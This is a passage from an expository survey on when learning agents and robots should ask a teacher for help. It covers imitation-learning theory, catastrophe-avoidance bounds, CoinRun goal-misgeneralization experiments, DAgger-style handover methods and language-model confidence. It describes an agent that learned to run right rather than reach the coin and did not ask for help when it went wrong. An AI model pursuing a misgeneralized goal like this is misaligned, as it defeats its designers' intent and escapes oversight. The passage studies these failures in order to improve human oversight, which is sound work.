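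Crossing out hypotheses also works only if the teacher's answers contain no randomness. If a teacher picks one restaurant two thirds of the time and another the rest of the time, no single choice rules out a hypothesis that allows both.

### Asking when models of the teacher disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) extends the idea to teachers who act partly at random. The learner tries to act as the teacher would, in an environment that never restarts. It starts with a finite or infinite list of possible models of the teacher and gives each a prior weight. Each model assigns a probability to every action, given everything that has happened so far.

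Whenever the teacher acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps as plausible each model whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With *α* = 0.05, the learner keeps the first two and drops the third, which has only 1% of the total weight. With *α* = 0.005, it keeps all three.

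The learner then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the learner asks the teacher with the probability left over. Here is the calculation for two plausible models and two actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

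The learner takes action A with probability 0.6, takes action B with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If both models had given each action 0.5, it would never have asked, even though it couldn't have predicted the teacher's action. The learner asks only when the models disagree. Randomness in the teacher's behavior alone doesn't make it ask, because it can imitate that randomness by choosing at random itself.

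Taking the minimum is a precaution borrowed from a pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the learner never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the teacher would. Requests raise the total probability slightly, because the teacher may choose the same action when asked. If model 1 is true, the learner takes action B unaided 10% of the time, and the teacher chooses it when asked another 3% of the time, for a total of 13% instead of 10%. In general, if the learner asks with probability *θ*, an action is at most 1 + *θ* times as likely as it would be with the teacher in charge.

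These small excesses can compound. After ten steps with *θ* = 0.3, a particular sequence of actions could be up to 1.3¹⁰ (nearly 14) times as likely as under the teacher. But anything the teacher would never do still has zero probability.

### What the theorems guarantee, and a test run

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem on requests limits the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over all time. Let *w*₀ be the prior weight of the true model and |*A*| the number of possible actions. Then

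expected sum of *θ*³ ≤ |*A*| *α*⁻³ (24/*w*₀ + 12).

Since the right-hand side is finite and the sum has infinitely many terms, the request probability must approach zero, but requests may never stop entirely. For example, a learner that asks with probability 1/√*t* at step *t* satisfies a bound of this kind. It makes about 2,000 requests in its first million steps and about 20,000 in its first hundred million, so its request rate falls from 0.2% to 0.02%.

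The other guarantees depend on the true model always remaining plausible. If it does, the learner's own action probabilities converge to the teacher's. The probability that it ever stops being plausible is at most *α*/*w*₀. Halving *α* halves that bound but multiplies the bound on requests by eight. Choosing *α* well also requires an estimate of *w*₀, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general advice on how to get one.

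They also bound the probability of bad events without needing a definition of "bad". If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the teacher acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the learner acting, provided the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The bound covers disasters of any size, whereas earlier guarantees for imitation assumed a limit on how bad an outcome could be.

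The bound shrinks very slowly, however. Suppose there are two possible actions, and that *w*₀ = 0.1 and *α* = 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the formula gives a probability below 1 only for events that the teacher would cause with a probability below about *e*⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. There is also up to a 10% chance that the true model drops out and the guarantee doesn't apply. In practice, the theorem gives a useful limit only for events that the teacher would essentially never cause, not for those that are merely rare.

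Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency. The teacher recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the teacher says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, giving 3¹² (about half a million) possible models. A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations at least 100 times better than the right one does.

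Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner made about 487 requests per run, and no client ever quit. The request rate was 1.5% across all steps, but on most steps no client needed a recommendation. On the steps where one did, the rate was about 4%.

The learner was very cautious in these runs, with *α* set at 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading model gave one recommendation for the second client a 22% probability. Another model, about four million times less likely than the leading one, gave it 11%. That model was still plausible enough to count, so the learner used 11%.

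The theorem doesn't explain why so few requests were enough. If all the models start with equal weight, its bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 because each probability is at most 1. The run shows that, on a small problem where the true model is on the list, the rule can work far better than the proof guarantees.

### Asking when a case is unlike earlier ones

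Keeping a weight for every possible model of a teacher is impractical in most realistic settings. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of how similar the present case is to earlier ones.

In this setting, an agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming none has happened yet. The agent should maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Averaging them would hide how risk builds up over many rounds. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round also averages 99.9%, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

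Regret here is the teacher's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the total regret and the request rate to approach zero as the number of rounds *T* grows. The agent learns only from the teacher's answers. It never observes its payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

What makes those answers useful for other cases is an assumption called local generalization. Let *π*(*x*) be the teacher's action on input *x*, and *μ*(*x*, *a*) the payoff of action *a* on that input. For any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

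|*μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x′*.

Applying the teacher's answer from one case to a similar one lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. If *L* is 0.1 per millimeter, using the doctor's decision about one for the other lowers that chance by at most one percentage point.

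Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any algorithm whose request rate goes to zero, there are problems on which its regret approaches 1, meaning that catastrophe is nearly certain even though the teacher would certainly have avoided it.

A numerical version of their construction shows why. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line with 10,000 sections, and there are a million rounds. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and never exceeds 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to choose in another. An agent that makes 1,000 requests has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the agent's chance of avoiding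 catastrophe in all of them is about (1 − 1/40,000)⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 77,000.

With 10,000 requests, the agent could have asked once in every section and been safe. But if an algorithm's request budget is a vanishing share of the rounds as their number grows, there is always a harder problem with more sections than the budget can cover. This worst case relies on teachers whose behavior can be arbitrarily complicated.

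The positive result therefore requires a limit on how complicated the teacher can be. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the teacher's, and this class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that is told the right answer every time. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The VC condition is easier to meet, but it is enough only if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region.

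The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class, and reduces the weights of policies whose actions differ from the teacher's. To keep learning, the agent asks the teacher in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and finds the action that policy would take. It then looks for the nearest earlier input on which it asked for help and the teacher took that action. If that input is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the teacher.

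The check compares actions as well as inputs. Suppose the algorithm proposes to send home a patient with a 3.1 mm spot. If the agent has seen the doctor send home a patient with a 3 mm spot, it goes ahead. If the patients it has seen the doctor send home had spots no larger than 1 mm, it asks the doctor, even if it has seen the doctor order a biopsy for a 3.05 mm spot.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the check limits the loss from each mistake to *L* times the permitted distance, so multiplying the two bounds the regret. When inputs are points on a line, regret falls roughly as *T*^(−1/3) and the request rate roughly as *T*^(−1/6), so halving the request rate takes 64 times as many rounds.

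These rates leave out constants, so a designer can't use them to predict the number of requests. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give explicit numbers for a simpler algorithm that handles inputs on a line. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the teacher once in each, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval many times, it splits it in half and asks again in each half. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, *L* = 1, and the teacher switches from one action to the other at a single cutoff. With a suitable interval length, a million rounds need at most about 158,000 requests (16%), and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. With a hundred million rounds, these limits fall to 5% and 0.04 points.

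### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, since a delivery robot that never leaves its depot avoids every crash but delivers nothing. In their setting, each action affects which situations come next, some actions are irreversible, and the environment never resets. They define the agent's regret as the teacher's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then act separately. If the teacher ends up with permanently high reward ("Heaven") and the agent with permanently low reward ("Hell"), the agent's regret is close to the maximum.

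Their proof goes through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. They start with an ordinary algorithm that learns the right answer after every round, and no mistake is catastrophic. They convert it into one that asks only at random and learns from those rounds alone. If it asks in one round in ten, its regret is at most ten times what the original would have over a tenth as many rounds.
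2. They add the check for unfamiliar inputs, so that the agent follows the converted algorithm on familiar states and asks on unfamiliar ones. This produces an agent that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the teacher.
3. They prove that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the teacher. The algorithm itself doesn't change.

The last step works even though avoiding catastrophe in one environment doesn't generally earn much reward there. The agent never sees its payoffs, so they can't affect what it does, and the guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues choose payoff functions that describe where the agent's actions lead. The guarantee then implies that the agent visits nearly the same states as the teacher, with nearly the same probabilities. The regret in reward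 is at most *T* + 1 times the regret in avoiding catastrophe, which is small enough for the average regret in reward per step to go to zero.

The result scales poorly with *n*, the number of values needed to describe a state. Both the total regret and the number of requests can grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). At that rate, halving the request rate takes 16 times as many steps when *n* = 1, about 4 million times as many when *n* = 10, and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times as many when *n* = 100. This happens because the agent needs past answers close to every state it may visit. Covering a line with intervals a tenth of its length takes 10 intervals, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with cells a tenth of its width takes 10 billion cells.

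Irreversible errors don't seem to be why learning is so slow. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for environments where every error is recoverable has the same exponent. They suggest that a set of examples collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of requests, but they don't prove it.

Earlier results avoided the problem of dimension by making other assumptions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that sometimes delegates actions to an advisor in an environment with traps. The bound applies only when the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite, so the agent can eventually ask about everything. However, the agent can do better than its advisor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that the agent can approach optimal reward if the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance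 of taking the best one.

### When the assumptions fail

Each of these learners decides whether to ask by measuring either how much its models of the teacher disagree or how far the current case is from one the teacher has already answered. They don't state their confidence, so an overconfident report can't mislead them. The models can still agree on a wrong answer, and two cases that look close can call for different actions, but the proofs assume that neither happens.

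**The true teacher may be outside the model class.** In the bar example, suppose there are three patrons, and Ann starts a fight unless Bob and Cat are both there to stop her, but the learner assumes there is a single peacemaker. It asks about a night when Ann was alone, learns that there was a fight, and concludes that Ann is the instigator. It then asks about a night with only Ann and Bob, learns that there was a fight again, and concludes that Cat is the peacemaker. Only one hypothesis is left, so the learner has no disagreement to prompt another question, and it wrongly predicts peace every time Ann and Cat come without Bob.

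Li, Littman and Walsh acknowledge this problem. Their limit on the number of requests should hold even if the truth is outside the class, but the learner's predictions may then be wrong, so a falling request rate is not evidence that it has learned the right thing. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) drop the assumption that the truth is in the class and find that learning can be much slower, even on simple problems.

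Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner has the same weakness. If every plausible model gives an action a probability of 0.9 in a situation where the teacher would almost never take it, the learner doesn't ask, so it doesn't get the answer that would correct it. They write that it is often unrealistic to assume the class contains the true teacher. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but haven't proved it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume that the teacher's policy is in a known class. If it isn't, their distance check would still limit how bad each mistake could be, but Hedge would no longer be guaranteed to make few mistakes.

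**The similarity measure may be wrong.** Suppose the risk of cancer jumps for spots larger than 3 mm. An agent that compares spots only by size will treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly identical and apply the answer for one to the other. If the risk rises by 29 percentage points over that 0.1 mm, *L* has to be about 2.9 per millimeter, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. If the risk jumps all at once at 3 mm, no value of *L* works. A better measure would treat the two sizes as far apart, but designing it requires knowing about the jump in advance.

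The problem is worse if the distance measure leaves out the feature that matters, as with a learner in the video game CoinRun that failed to detect it. Two cases that differ only in that feature are then at distance zero, so no distance threshold, however strict, will trigger a request. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. The algorithm is easier to run because the agent doesn't need to know *L*, but an operator who doesn't know *L* can't work out how much protection the guarantee provides.

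Some assumption like local generalization is unavoidable. Without it, a single wrong action can reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to zero, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that no algorithm with a vanishing request rate can do this in general, even when the teacher's policy comes from a simple class.

**The teacher may be wrong.** Plaut and colleagues' guarantees all compare the agent with its teacher. If the teacher is 99.99% safe in each round, its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely is about 37%, and an agent that matches it perfectly does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that a high-stakes system should have a teacher who is almost always safe, and that if no such teacher exists, it may be better not to build the system. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner likewise keeps an event unlikely only if it would have been unlikely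 with the teacher in control. If the teacher makes a mistake once in 100 cases, a successful imitator will learn to make it too.

Inconsistent teachers cause a further problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow the teacher's choices to be random and to depend on everything that has happened so far, including how many requests the teacher has already answered. However, their bound on bad events doesn't allow the choices to depend on the number of requests answered. Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input. A doctor who is more careful in the morning than late at night doesn't meet this assumption unless the input includes the time of day.

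## Experiments with learning agents that have a teacher to ask

The proofs assume that a learner can recognize when it needs help. Experiments can test this by recording whether its internal uncertainty signal rises before a mistake, after it, or not at all. Most of these experiments use video games, driving simulators or simulated robots. The teacher is usually another program, and the experimenter can often find out what would have happened without help.

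### The misplaced coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a randomly generated level to reach a coin. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin is always at the far right. In the test levels it can be anywhere, and the agent often jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall. The agent has learned to go right instead of to get the coin, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Training rewards couldn't reveal the problem because both goals earned the same amount.

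The researchers trained a second agent on levels with the coin moved and used it as a simulated overseer. When the first agent asked for help, the second chose the action for that one time step. The first agent didn't learn from these answers.

They tried five signals, all based on the agent's action probabilities: the highest probability, the probability of the chosen action, the raw scores (logits) behind each of these, and the entropy of the full distribution. They set thresholds at percentiles of each signal's values on the training levels. For example, with the threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent asks whenever its highest probability is lower than it was on 80% of training steps. Each experiment used 1,000 random seeds.

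Asking for help always beat acting alone, even at low request rates, and the five signals worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to the coin.

A threshold at the 20th percentile produces a 20% request rate on the training levels by construction, and it produced very nearly 20% on the test levels. The same was true of the other percentiles. So the agent's overall confidence was about the same when the coin had moved as when it hadn't.

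Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It learns to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible, and scores a new observation by its distance from the center. It barely beat the action signals when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of a misplaced coin.

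Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, worked significantly better than using the action signals and about as well as anomaly detection. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

As a rough calculation, suppose the overseer can steer the agent to the coin if it makes a request on any of the ten steps before it. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps will make at least one request in that stretch 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An agent that makes the same number of requests, but only at the wall, will never make one there. With a fixed request budget, asking at random can therefore work better than using a signal to decide when to ask.

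To find out how much better a request policy could be, the researchers trained two policies directly on the test levels, which a designer usually can't do. One took the raw image as input, and the other took only the agent's internal representation. Both far outperformed every other method and even the overseer playing alone.

| What the request policy sees | Request rate, coin present | Request rate, coin absent |
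|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first policy asked only when there was a coin. The second asked less often when there was one, and tended to ask near ledges. Many of the test levels have the coin on a ledge, so asking near ledges works well even if the policy can't detect coins.

Trinh and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. In training, going right always led to the coin, so the agent could earn its reward without recognizing one, and PPO, the algorithm that trained it, didn't encourage it to keep information that didn't affect its reward. If they are right, no threshold on a signal from inside this agent can reliably trigger a request when the coin is misplaced. They also conclude that a request strategy must be tailored to the algorithm that trained the agent,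 but their evidence, from one algorithm and one game, is too narrow to establish this.

### Random asking across 19 environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested whether the pattern holds more widely. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot manipulation tasks. At each step, a request policy decides whether the agent or a simulated overseer is in control. The overseer isn't available during training. The test tasks differ from the training tasks, with larger grids, harder game levels, or objects in new shapes and colors.

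Each request reduces the agent's reward by a fraction *α* of the average reward per step that the overseer earns on the test tasks. At *α* = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task earns about zero. The final score combines results for a range of *α*, so a method can't win just by doing well at one value of *α*.

A designer in this setting has to choose a threshold without trying it on the test tasks or with the overseer. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the setup on the training tasks. The agent, which is good at these tasks, stands in for the overseer, and a weaker version of it stands in for the agent. For the robot tasks, the agent learned from 100 demonstrations and the weaker version from 10. They then use the threshold that does best in the simulation for the test.

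The rehearsal requires some idea of how badly the agent will do on the test tasks, so that the researchers can make the weaker version about as bad. They excluded environments where they couldn't get a close enough match, and they note that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those. The results below therefore come from environments that suit the rehearsal.

The comparison covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. Methods that used the rehearsal performed best in 14 of the 19 environments, but no single method was best in more than three. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

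Signals from the action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but anomaly detection did better in the experiment with the moved coin. The kind of change may explain the difference, since YRC-Bench makes the CoinRun levels harder instead of just moving the coin. A harder jump may well make an agent uncertain about what to do, but a misplaced coin should not make it uncertain if it has never learned to notice coins.

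In three environments, simple signals came close to request policies trained directly on the test tasks. One was a grid puzzle with deadly lava, where the agent's confidence dropped near the edge. No simple signal came close in the robot tasks. When packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best simple signal scored 0.73, and the worst policy trained on the test tasks scored 0.83. The gaps in the other four robot tasks were larger, at 21–40%.

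Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of these gaps. Choosing thresholds under the true test conditions instead of in rehearsal made little difference in most environments, but replacing the threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19. So the main weakness was the reliance on simple rules, such as a cutoff on one score, rather than how the cutoffs were tuned. The trained networks also did better in 15 environments when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal state, which fits the CoinRun result.

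### Robots that decide when to hand over

The agents in these two studies don't learn from the help they get, but many robots do. A robot that learns only by copying demonstrations can fail after a small error, because the error may take it into a situation that no demonstration covers. A 2011 method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by collecting the teacher's actions for the situations the robot gets into and retraining the robot on them. Later versions let the robot decide when to hand control to the teacher.

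Zhang and Cho introduced SafeDAgger, one of the first of these methods, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). It trains a separate model to predict whether the car's next action would differ too much from the teacher's, so the car can decide when to hand over control without consulting the teacher first. EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several copies of the robot's policy and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. LazyDAgger (2021) uses a stricter threshold for ending help than for starting it. With a single threshold, a robot near the borderline would keep passing control back and forth, and each switch interrupts the teacher.

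Disagreement among copies can miss situations that are familiar but difficult, such as threading a ring over a peg. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds an estimate of risk, based on the robot's chance of finishing the task from where it is. The robot hands control to the teacher if either disagreement or risk is high. It takes control back only when its chosen action is close to the teacher's and its risk is below the median for situations it has been in. The user sets a limit on how often the robot asks. If the limit is 1% of time steps, the thresholds for asking are the 99th percentiles of disagreement and risk in past situations.

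In a simulated ring-and-peg task, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Dropping either disagreement or risk as a criterion for asking for help reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. Hoque and colleagues also had 10 people supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game. On average, the robots asked for help 7.9 times per session and completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 22.1 requests and 3.0 completed tasks with SafeDAgger.

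A signal based on disagreement can cause both missed and excessive requests for help, as *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows in a driving simulator. When the car in front turned suddenly and the agent needed help, disagreement stayed below the threshold, so the agent didn't ask. Later in training, disagreement exceeded the threshold on a curve the agent could already handle, so it asked unnecessarily.

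AIM learns a score for how likely the teacher would be to step in. Training pushes the score toward +1 for the agent's action when it differs from the teacher's, and toward −1 for the teacher's own action. Training also spreads high scores back to earlier moments, so that the agent can ask for help before it gets into trouble. After 2,000 steps of teacher involvement, the agent drove the test routes alone with an 82% success rate, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the teacher. AIM and ThriftyDAgger asked for help on similar shares of their training steps (24% and 21%), so AIM's advantage seems to come from better-chosen requests. Without the step that spreads scores backward, AIM's success rate fell to 57%.

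The teacher in these tests was a trained program that could answer at any moment, and Cai and colleagues did no experiments with people. AIM also doesn't entirely avoid the problem of fixed percentiles. It asks for help when the score is in the top 5% of scores from situations the agent has handled alone, so in similar situations it will keep starting requests about 5% of the time, however skilled the agent becomes.

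### Predicting failure directly

Another approach is to train the request rule on actual failures. Sun, Li and Tian (2026) do this in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, where a robot policy asks another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, for help instead of a person. They put the robot in thousands of saved situations, let it continue several times from each, and recorded how often it failed. They then trained a small network to predict the failure rate from the policy's internal features, the robot's position and its planned movements.

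The robot asked for help in 61 of 200 test episodes and succeeded in all of the other 139. The policy alone fails in 4.5% of episodes, so about six of those 139 would have failed if the requests had been unrelated to difficulty. The network therefore seems to have avoided missed requests, at least in this test.

But the robot also made many excessive requests. Sun and colleagues returned it to 59 of the points where it had first asked for help and let it continue from each one five times without help. It succeeded 77.6% of the time. Under the cost rule for a single request, and assuming the helper never fails, such requests are worth making on average only if a failure is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a request. On one set of easy tasks, the robot succeeded in 95.8% of the reruns, so a failure would have to be more than about 24 times as bad. The researchers think the training data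 for those tasks contained too many failures, which would make the network overestimate the chance of failure.

Astra handed control straight back in 48 of the 61 episodes. It acted in the other 13, and eight of those succeeded (62%). In the reruns, the robot continued alone from the same 13 points and succeeded 51% of the time. With so few episodes, it is hard to tell whether Astra's help made a difference.

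### Asking for the right kind of help

A robot may need to know what the user wants, or it may need someone to show it how to do the task. KnowNo, the conformal planner, handles only the first problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the conformal approach to both.

Their robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and describes these outcomes in words. A vision-language model then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. As in KnowNo, conformal calibration determines which options to keep. The robot acts if only one movement remains and asks the user a question if several options remain. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and uses that person's demonstration to improve its policy.

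This matters because taking over from the robot requires far more effort from a person than answering a question, but an answer doesn't help a robot that lacks the skill, such as one that can't insert a block into any hole and asks which hole the user prefers. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that don't calibrate the model's judgments. However, each round of training changes the policy, and a conformal guarantee covers only the policy that produced the calibration examples.

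### How answers change the learner's uncertainty

In most of these systems, a teacher's answer affects the robot's uncertainty only after retraining. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, update it immediately. Their robot puts an interval around each action it predicts and asks for help when the interval is too wide. Let *q* be the width on one side of the prediction, *α* the share of the teacher's actions that may fall outside the interval, *p* the probability of seeing the teacher's action at that step, and *γ* a step size. Each time the robot sees what the teacher would do, it updates

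*q* ← *q* + (*γ*/*p*)(miss − *α*),

where "miss" is 1 if the teacher's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside. With *α* = 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles where about one action in ten is a miss. Dividing by *p* makes each observation count for more when observations are rare.

The new method helped most when what the teacher wanted changed, and had little or no advantage otherwise. In one simulation, the robot had learned to put a cup in one place, and partway through the teacher began to want it somewhere else. With the new method, the teacher's involvement immediately rose from about 20% of steps to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger it stayed close to 30%, and at the change all of the teacher's actions fell outside the robot's intervals, compared with at most 40% for the new method. Copies of a policy that have all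 learned the old behavior can keep agreeing after it has become wrong. A real robot arm that had learned to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines also asked for more help when its human teacher switched to a zigzag.

The rise in requests depended partly on feedback the robot hadn't asked for. In the main experiments, the teacher also stepped in at random on 20% of steps. Without this, a robot with narrow intervals would face the selective-labels problem. Random feedback is a simple remedy because it doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of when it needs help.

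### Correcting a teacher's answers

A learner can also discover that its teacher is wrong in a predictable way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a forecaster that can pay for another forecast and adjust it before using it.

Suppose the system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. An outside expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with an additional random error whose average square is 1. The expert's raw forecasts therefore have an average squared error of 3² + 1 = 10, which is worse than the system's own. Subtracting 3 degrees from them reduces the error to 1, which makes asking the expert well worth a penalty of 0.5.

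The system has to learn the correction from the answers it requests. If it has learned to subtract only 1 degree so far, the remaining error is 2² + 1 = 5, and the expert still appears not to be worth asking. A system that judged the expert by results to date would stop asking and never learn the rest of the correction.

The proposed algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, estimates how good each expert's answers could become once corrected, and uses an optimistic value while this estimate is uncertain. This leads to more requests early on. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm for a queue of reviewers has the same effect, but it gets there by using a pessimistic estimate of the system's own accuracy. Under the assumptions made for Response-Aware UCB, total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

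On one synthetic and three weather datasets, the system's total of squared error and fees was 2–7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. Most of this gain seems to come from the corrections, since a simpler request rule with the same correction method did equally well on three of the four datasets. The system also asked less often when the fee was higher. On one weather dataset, it asked in 96% of rounds at the lowest fee and in 0.1% when the fee was 50 times as high.

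These results may not carry over to human teachers, whose errors may be less regular than those of the forecasting programs and simulated sensors that served as experts. The system also learned the true temperature after every round, whether or not it had asked, so it could always check its own forecasts. An agent that never learns whether its unreviewed decisions were right would have a harder problem.

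### When the teacher is no longer there

Testing a robot only with a teacher present can lead people to greatly overestimate how well it will do alone. Hoque and colleagues tested the same trained robots both ways on the ring-and-peg task. The ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when it could ask for help and in 73 of 100 when it couldn't. The SafeDAgger robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with help available and in 24 of 100 without it.

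The robot's own signal can become misleading in the same way. A teacher who steps in keeps the robot close to situations it can handle. Once the teacher is gone, small errors can take it into situations where nobody has compared its signal with its error rate. A signal that depends on the teacher's answers also stops adapting. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the interval width doesn't change when no answer arrives, so the robot's measure of uncertainty doesn't adjust if its task changes after the teacher has left.

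Success rates alone can't show whether an agent's signal for requesting help rises before it fails. AIM's 82% success rate shows that the agent kept most of its skill without the teacher, but not whether its signal was high in the runs that failed. Two robots might each succeed in 73 of 100 attempts alone, but if the signal rises before all 27 failures in one robot and before none in the other, only the first could be trusted to stop and wait for help.

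A direct test would keep computing the signal after the teacher has left, ignore the requests it triggers, and compare the signal with the failures that follow. Sun and colleagues' reruns come close to this, but their robot policy was frozen and had learned nothing from its helper. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) study a robot that does learn from its teacher, who decides when to take over. Training also produces a safety threshold for the learner's uncertainty, which they propose using to predict how well the fully trained learner will perform in different kinds of situation.

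## Language models' stated confidence and their decisions to escalate

Game-playing agents and robots decide when to ask for help by computing a signal from their internal workings. With a language model, people can also ask how sure it is, and users of many commercial models have no other signal. This stated confidence helps only if it tracks how often the model is wrong, and even then the model may not use it to decide whether to escalate.

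### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask it for a number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 10.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence score can be the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. This works less well for longer answers, because the model may split probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "the FBI" and "the Federal Bureau of Investigation", which lowers the score for each.

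Repeated sampling avoids that problem. The model answers the same question several times, and the score depends on how well the answers agree in meaning. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. Five different ways of naming the FBI would count as full agreement. But repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed. It also needs finished answers, so it can't give an early warning during a long task, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Step Matters*.

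The fourth method is to train a probe on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. This requires access to the activations and thousands of answers that researchers have marked as right or wrong.

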